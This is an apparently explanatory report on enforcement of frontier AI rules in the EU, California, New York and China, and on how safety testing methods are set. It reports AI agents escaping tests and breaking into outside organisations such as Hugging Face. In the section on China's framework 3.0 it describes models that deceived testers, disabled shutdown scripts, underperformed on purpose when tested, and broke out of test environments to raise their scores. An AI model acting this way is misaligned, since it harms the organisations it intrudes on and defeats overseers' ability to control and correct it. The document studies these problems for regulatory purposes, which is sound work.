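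The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A company that dismisses someone who reported a breach must prove that it had another, justified reason. Workers can report directly to the AI Office through an online tool. Uuk reported the tool's launch in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* in December 2025. Mätzler adds that the office has a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model.

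California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that the company has broken the law, whether they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The same protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and normally pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter.

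This protection would not cover a salesperson who discovers that the company hid a test result, although California's general whistleblower law might help. It probably would not cover an outside tester working under contract either. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law.

Most leading laboratories are in California, and staff who report to a European regulator could lack protection under both Californian and European law. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office in Brussels, but SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the people an employee may tell, and a European country's employment law may not help someone dismissed in California. Telling the state's Attorney General first would be safer.

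### The steps from a conversation to a fine

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with EU privacy law, where enforcement is split between national authorities, some of them short of resources. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, can take progressively stronger steps:

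| Step | What the Commission can do | What a provider risks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss the provider's practices informally | Closer scrutiny |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | A fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for failing to comply |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so | A fine for refusing access |
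| Required measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for failing to carry out the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the provider for these failures or for breaking the Act's other rules on its models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The office used the first step in the year before its powers took effect, when it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This reluctance extended to the training-data summary, which was already mandatory.

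The Commission can start a structured dialogue with the provider before it evaluates a model or requires measures. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, a company that had let an agent escape during a test might commit to running all similar tests without an internet connection. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

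The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. The same 3% limit applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for those failures, but the article does not contain that figure.

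#### Interim measures and the right to reply

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs the cases that can end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists it as in force from 10 August 2026. Article 5 of the regulation lets the European Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens a case. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

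Otherwise, the Commission opens proceedings, investigates and sends the company its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission sets deadlines for the earlier information requests case by case, without this minimum. If the findings arrive on Monday 1 March 2027, the period starts on the next working day, and the earliest possible deadline is 22 March. The company can ask for more time. Its argument is limited to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes.

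The company can see the Commission's file once it receives the preliminary findings. Under Article 8, it gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually see unredacted documents, but may not share them with the company. Under Article 9, a company that supplied a document may have to identify each business secret in it and justify each claim of secrecy. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the document as containing no secrets.

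These arrangements matter because some of the best evidence against one developer may come from another. The Commission could use a competitor's description of a better system to show that a company's containment was poor. The accused company's outside experts could then challenge the comparison without revealing the competitor's design to their client.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case. It can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the systemic risks of the company's model have changed significantly. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

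### What the AI Office has asked since August

Accounts of the first information requests differ on dates and recipients. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August. This fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with EU technology commissioner Virkkunen published on 26 August, which reported that the Commission had first used its powers that week.

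Virkkunen named no companies then, and said the Commission had not sent the safety requests to every developer of the most advanced models because it was already in close dialogue with some. In the safety requests, the Commission asked developers how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, a larger group than the one that received the safety requests.

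Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies she did not name. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both American companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerned the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

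*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The topics of the requests closely match those in the August interview, so Euronews was probably describing the same requests. The European Commission had also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor new models.

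The Commission then asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. A company that had disclosed only its most famous incident would now have to list the others or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

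*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute.

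An unnamed Commission official said that the office would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's position makes sense as policy, because a hospital network failure does the same harm whether or not the agent responsible was on sale, but the Act's text gives it less support. The exemption depends on whether a model has gone on the market, and an accident does not put a model on the market. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this phrase refers to tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Scannell's reading seems stronger for an unreleased model.

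The Commission may not need to win that argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe that must meet Article 55. Those models may share security staff, monitoring software and much of their training with the one that escaped. If the replies show that a company could not detect a break-in by its own agent, the Commission can ask whether the company secures the models on sale any better. It could then base a case on those models and use the escape as evidence.

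### California, New York and a disputed promise

American state penalties are far smaller. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this fine. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

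A company with $20 billion in revenue that committed ten violations would pay at most $10 million in California, or 0.05% of its revenue. In New York it would pay at most $28 million, or 0.14%. Delaying a major release by a few days could easily cost the company more. The penalties may still matter, because a court's finding that a company broke its safety promises could damage its reputation and help people suing it for other reasons.

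A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it could be to get such a finding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" risk for cyber capability. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

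OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The company had no definitive test for such autonomy, but indirect tests suggested the model lacked it.

A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant and whether indirect tests were good enough. A company should not easily benefit from ambiguity in a document it wrote, but a judge might hesitate to penalize it for breaking an unclear promise. The Midas Project could not sue for the penalty, because only the Attorney General can.

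More general laws may prove more useful. The Attorney General's November lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not cover. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the hack under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

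#### The federal campaign against state laws

The state laws also face opposition in Washington. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed officials to identify burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws.

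An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration needs Congress to pass a law overriding the statute or a court to find it invalid, for instance because it interferes too much with trade between states. New York has meanwhile gone ahead with registering developers.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A federal law that removed the state rules without replacing them will probably be harder to pass when the new members take their seats in January. Congress could still replace the state rules with national safety duties, which many companies would prefer to separate rules in each state.

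### Can an authority prove that a measure was not "appropriate"?

Some breaches are easy to prove, such as failing to publish a framework on the company's website or filing an incident report late. It is much harder to prove that a risk team lacked "appropriate" resources, because the Code sets no minimum and every company can say that its situation is different.

If a company gives its risk team 2% of its computing power and a competitor gives 5%, the difference alone is weak evidence of negligence, since the competitor may have more dangerous models or less efficient tests. The Commission would have good evidence if the company's risk officer had asked in writing for two more weeks to repeat a cyber test with a larger budget, the head of product had refused, and the test later showed that the model had passed a tier. To learn this, the Commission would need the company's own documents or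 an employee willing to describe what happened, which makes whistleblower protection especially valuable.

The Commission can also replace a vague duty with a precise one. Under Article 93, it could tell the company to repeat the test by a certain date with a budget of 50 million tokens per task. The company could dispute whether the measure was justified, but it would be much easier to establish whether the company had complied. Ignoring the measure is a separate ground for a fine, as is giving a misleading answer to an information request. A false incident count, for example, is easier to prove than a poor safety culture. California's Attorney General has no similar power under SB 53 to turn a developer's vague promise into a specific instruction.

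All of this takes skilled people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the safety unit was still less than half the size the Code's chairs had recommended. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

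If 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, a unit of 40 has fewer than three people for each. That may be enough to read every Model Report and ask sensible questions, but not to handle many contested cases at once. If each investigation occupied eight specialists, three investigations would take 60% of the unit while companies continued to release models and report incidents. The office can hire outside experts for evaluations, but its own staff still have to decide what to test and defend the results in court.

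Pour Demain and two other organisations want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself, including figures for computing power and test results. Their open letter (also summarised by Uuk) calls on the Commission to follow up its information requests with every step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Checking the figures deserves priority, because a regulator that relies on a company's own numbers will mostly find the breaches the company has recorded.

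Even a well-staffed regulator can be slow. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission enforces with a larger and more experienced team. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine on the company, €120 million, two years later. A frontier developer could replace its best model several times in that period. When a model is already dangerous, interim measures are therefore much more useful than the prospect of a large fine, provided the office can quickly find enough evidence to justify them.

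## Why the rules leave methods open, and who is filling them in

To fine a company for poor testing, the European Commission has to show what adequate testing would have looked like at the time. The Code rarely specifies this in advance. It mostly uses terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and what these require changes as researchers and developers find better methods. A signatory that tested its 2025 model well could therefore breach the Code by running the same tests on its 2027 model.

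The law leaves methods open in many fields. Drivers know in advance how fast a speed limit allows them to go, but a court decides afterwards whether they met a duty to drive with reasonable care. The duty covers fog, ice and situations nobody foresaw, but drivers can't be certain they are complying with it.

### What the two phrases mean

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce that risk at a given time. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether the company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

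The term a measure uses therefore matters. A company's evaluations, elicitation and safeguard tests must be at least "state of the art". The number of risk scenarios it writes and the staff it gives its risk team only have to be "appropriate", so the company can more easily argue that common practice was enough for these.

German courts have worked with similar distinctions for decades. In a 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court separated the generally accepted rules of technology, which most practitioners follow, from the state of the art, which reflects the latest technical developments. It placed the state of science and technology above both, as a standard that can require precautions engineers don't yet know how to build. The court upheld the open wording of Germany's nuclear law, partly because a fixed rule would have made it harder to keep safety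 up to date. The Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest of these three standards. Its "state of the art" covers parts of the other two, because it includes research as well as working technology.

The definition of best practice is circular, because the companies the AI Office judges by it also decide what it is. If they all test their models' hacking ability with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, that budget becomes best practice, even if it makes every model look safer than it is.

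Outsiders as well as companies can advance the state of the art. The UK's institute showed how much a larger budget improved models' cyber results, which gave the AI Office grounds to call the smaller budget outdated, regardless of what the companies were doing. The recitals also require signatories to read the Code together with the office's guidance, so the office could publish guidance on budgets without waiting for a new Code.

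However, the companies decide which outsiders see a model before release, and they employ many of the people who develop new tests. The Code also does not specify when a new method becomes part of the forefront. One convincing paper might be enough, or the office might have to wait until someone replicates the result.

Courts have dealt with lagging industries before. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The AI Office could make the same argument about a testing method, but it would have a harder case. Everyone could see that a radio worked, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deliberately underperforming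 on a test.

### A rule with numbers

China has set more exact requirements for the chatbots and image generators that companies offer to the public. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

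Both documents list 31 risks and describe how to test a service's answers for them:

| | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the main test bank | At least 2,000 (recommended) | At least 2,000 (reference appendix) |
| Questions drawn for each test | At least 1,000 | At least 1,000 (reference appendix) |
| Ways of checking the answers | By hand, by keyword and by classification model | By hand and by technical means (reference appendix) |
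| Answers that must be free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | At least 90% (main requirements) |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | At least 95% of 300 or more (reference appendix) |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | No more than 5% of 300 or more | No more than 5% of 300 or more (reference appendix) |

These figures are less binding than they look. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and in the 2025 version only the 90% pass rate appears in the main requirements. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for Reference", although a note on the pass rate refers to that appendix for the test method.

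The numbers matter in practice because of China's filing system. Under the 2024 document, a provider that files its service with the authorities should submit an assessment report signed by at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, though one person may sign in two capacities. The 2025 standard also supports filing, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET cautions in its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

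#### What the numbers achieve

If 890 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the service has missed the 90% mark, and nobody needs an expert on the state of the art to prove it. The provider can also check whether it passes before it files. A small company with no research department can follow the method as easily as Alibaba can.

The limit on refusals fills a gap in the Code. A provider could easily make a chatbot look safe by having it refuse anything sensitive, but under the Chinese method the chatbot would then fail the test on questions it should answer. Those questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, as well as gender, age and health.

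The method also stays more current than a fixed test. Providers are supposed to update their question banks at least once a month and their lists of banned keywords at least once a week, while the required pass rate stays the same.

#### What they miss

The standard sets how many questions to ask and how many the service must get right, but a provider can write its own questions as long as they cover all 31 risks in the recommended numbers. The choice of questions probably affects the score most, so two services that both score 92% may have taken tests of very different difficulty.

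The average can also hide a serious weakness. The bank needs as few as 20 questions on some risks, such as disclosing trade secrets. A random half of a 2,000-question bank would contain about ten of them, so a model could fail all ten and still score 99%.

The score also depends on who or what marks the answers. If 86% of a model's answers are acceptable, but the marking software wrongly approves 30% of the unacceptable ones, the model appears to score just over 90% and passes. The manual check guards against this, as long as the human markers agree on what the 31 risks mean.

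Companies also influence the detailed rules that govern them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the 2025 standard. But they did so once, in a published text that the authorities approved, so a company can't change what the text requires by changing its own habits, as it could under the Code's "best practice".

The 2024 document also lets a provider use a different measure if the provider explains it in detail and proves that it achieves the same safety effect. The provider must still record that it does not conform to the provision, so its overall result can be no better than "partially met". The Code is more open to alternatives, and its recitals treat a more efficient method with equal or better results as an advance in the state of the art.

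### Mostly a standard for content

The 31 risks have little to do with the dangers that frontier rules address. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

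The test measures whether a model's answers contain forbidden material. It doesn't measure how much the model could help an attacker or what it would do with tools and several hours to work, so a model could score 100% and still be able to break into a hospital's network or deceive its developer.

The 2024 document did mention such dangers. Providers were to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on misuses such as writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But that paragraph was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore ignore the paragraph and still report that it had fully met the requirements, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent of chapter 4.

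The same numbers would not work for weapons anyway. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests answers one in 20, so someone who tries 20 different wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. That chance may be tolerable for a rude joke but is plainly too high for instructions on spreading a pathogen.

#### What the newer framework adds

China deals with frontier risks in a separate series of documents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examined the second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The framework, which was not binding, warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and suggested keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of training data. To address loss of control, it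 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the standards committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes much further on loss of control. Its preface says that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control. It lists behaviour that Western evaluators also worry about, such as taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. It also describes models that broke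 out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

In response, the framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency plans that keep AI under human control. It grades risks by how people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, so that greater risks can get stronger measures. But the passages on deception and escape set no pass rate or number of trials. China is therefore exact about content, which a person can mark as acceptable or not, and much vaguer about frontier risks, as Europe is.

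This could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer noted that the committee published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and that ten days after the second it began recruiting organisations to write a standard on grading risks. China Briefing describes a resulting draft that sorts AI applications into five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". Each application is assigned the highest level it receives in any part of the assessment. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, although they judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks was behind America's.

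### Should the law fix the tests?

The best reason to leave methods open is that tests for frontier models quickly become outdated. Suppose a legislature in 2023 had required every developer to use a particular set of biology questions and had set the danger threshold at a typical PhD's score. Leading models now do better than such experts on open-ended questions, so they would all exceed the threshold, and the test could no longer be used to distinguish between them. Developers would still have to keep paying to run it, and the legislature might need years to replace it.

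If the rules set a fixed test, developers might also train their models to pass it and stop looking for dangers it doesn't cover. When the rules leave the method open, developers have some reason to keep looking, because the regulator can later ask why they ignored a method that others had published.

Those who want fixed tests can point to FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' safeguards. The companies' own reports could not have shown how much the safeguards differed, because each company had used its own attackers, budget and definition of success. Customers and regulators need common tests to compare models.

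A company that risks a large fine also deserves to know beforehand what it has to do. A duty that leaves the method open can lead to unequal treatment too, because a developer with 50 evaluation specialists can write a persuasive account of why its method is state of the art, while a smaller one with a better method may explain it badly.

The most practical argument for specifying methods in law is that breaches become easier to prove. If the law requires 100 trials and a company runs 20, an official can quickly establish the breach. But if it requires only a state-of-the-art test, the company can hire professors who sincerely believe that 20 good trials are worth more than 100 careless ones. The AI Office's safety unit is too small to handle many such disputes.

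Regulators could resolve much of this disagreement by setting minimum conditions rather than prescribing whole tests. The AI Office could require every cyber evaluation to include results at two computing budgets, use a stated number of trials and cover the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It could revise the numbers each year and let companies choose the tasks. Companies would still have to meet the state-of-the-art duty, so they couldn't defend a poor evaluation merely by showing that it had met the minimum.

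At first, companies would probably do no more than the minimum, as they often do. But this would still be an improvement for developers that now test less than that. The minimum should therefore cover choices that are easy to count and likely to matter for every model. A rule that prescribed the exact instructions testers give a model, for example, would go out of date almost at once.

#### Recording choices as choices

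Martino Lena proposes a solution that sets no minimum. Under the Code, a company has to justify many of its methods, but it largely decides for itself which decisions to explain and in how much detail. Under the proposal, the AI Office would publish its own list of the points at which developers make judgements that science alone can't settle, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and on what principle, and the office would not have to say which decision was right.

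The scoring of refusals shows how this could work. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing it. Its system card doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical detail. The office's list would have a separate entry for how companies score refusals. If 12 companies left refusals out and one counted them as failures, the office would know which company to question first.

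Better measurement won't settle some other decisions. When OpenAI released Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor, it treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard. It said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. More tests might show how much the company could still monitor, but someone would have to decide how much was enough.

Companies could fill in the list with stock phrases that reveal nothing, such as "we adopted a balanced approach to refusals." The office would need to ask for specific answers, such as one of three scoring methods, and check some of them against the company's logs. The list would also not stop a company from openly making a bad choice. But it would require few resources, and officials could start from examples that companies have already published. Martino Lena suggests including it in the next revision of the Code.

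### Who is writing the missing methods

The harmonised European standard that could eventually replace the Code would come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. However, the Commission's original 2023 request to them for AI standards covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models.

International standards are further along but less specific. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews its work, and an auditor can certify that a company meets it. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as they cover its provisions, so a certificate could help show that a company has sensible procedures. However, the standard does not specify how many trials a company should run in a test for biological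 weapons.

The AI Office has also paid for methods of its own. In July 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, covering the four risks that the Code specifies, wider effects on society, and software for testing AI agents. This is probably the most direct way to avoid the circular definition of best practice. If contractors build a better cyber test for the office, it can use that test itself and ask companies why theirs are weaker. The amount is small for the task, though, since a single large human study or a series of long agent runs can use up much of such a budget.

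#### NIST's common platform

In the United States, NIST launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to run the same tests on many models, using data that no developer has seen. Two groups of volunteers take part (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment in the order they arrive.

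NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margin of uncertainty. NIST keeps the test data secret, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and does the scoring itself, so each company can't choose the method that makes its model look best. This would remove two of the main obstacles to comparing developers' results.

So far, however, AITE has little to do with dangerous capabilities. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes all three as image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to expand the platform in four phases to hundreds of tests, and to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. A test of whether a model can help with pathogens or hacking could fit that design, but a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to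 take part.

NIST has continued to support the opposite approach with AI 200-2, its draft method for custom assessments. ANSI contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. The two projects can coexist because a hospital choosing an appointment assistant needs a test that suits its patients, while a regulator comparing five frontier models needs to give all five the same test.

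#### When institutes test the same model together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to find out whether testers from different governments can use a common method. In one exercise, led by Singapore, participants from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both a language model and people judged the answers.

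The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the automated judge's agreement with human reviewers also varied by language. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a safeguard might appear weaker in Telugu partly because the judge assesses Telugu responses less accurately. The participants concluded that testers needed translations that fit the local culture, better instructions for automated judges and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

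Disagreement between judges matters to a regulator at least as much as the scores. If an automated judge and a human reviewer can reach different conclusions about the same answer, whether a model meets a rule requiring 90% acceptable answers may depend on which of them judges it. A regulator could require every company to use the same judge, but it would then have to show that the judge is reliable in every language in which the companies sell their models.

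In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores, which was sensible in a field with few settled practices. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so small differences in its tools or in the number of attempts can change the outcome.

#### When developers test each other

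There are still few comparisons of how developers test for the same risk, and most rely on what the companies have published. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' elicitation, for example, was limited to what each had disclosed, so it would have missed a large computing budget that a company used but didn't mention.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. As a result, they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes, so which company's models did better depends on how the tester scores a refusal.

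The exercise was not a fair comparison, as OpenAI acknowledged, because each company knew its own models far better than its competitor's. A better comparison would give several companies the same model and ask each to measure, for example, the model's ability to break into a hospital's network. If one company reported a 20% success rate and another 60%, the difference could come only from their methods or from chance. The AI Office could then ask which method, if either, was state of the art.
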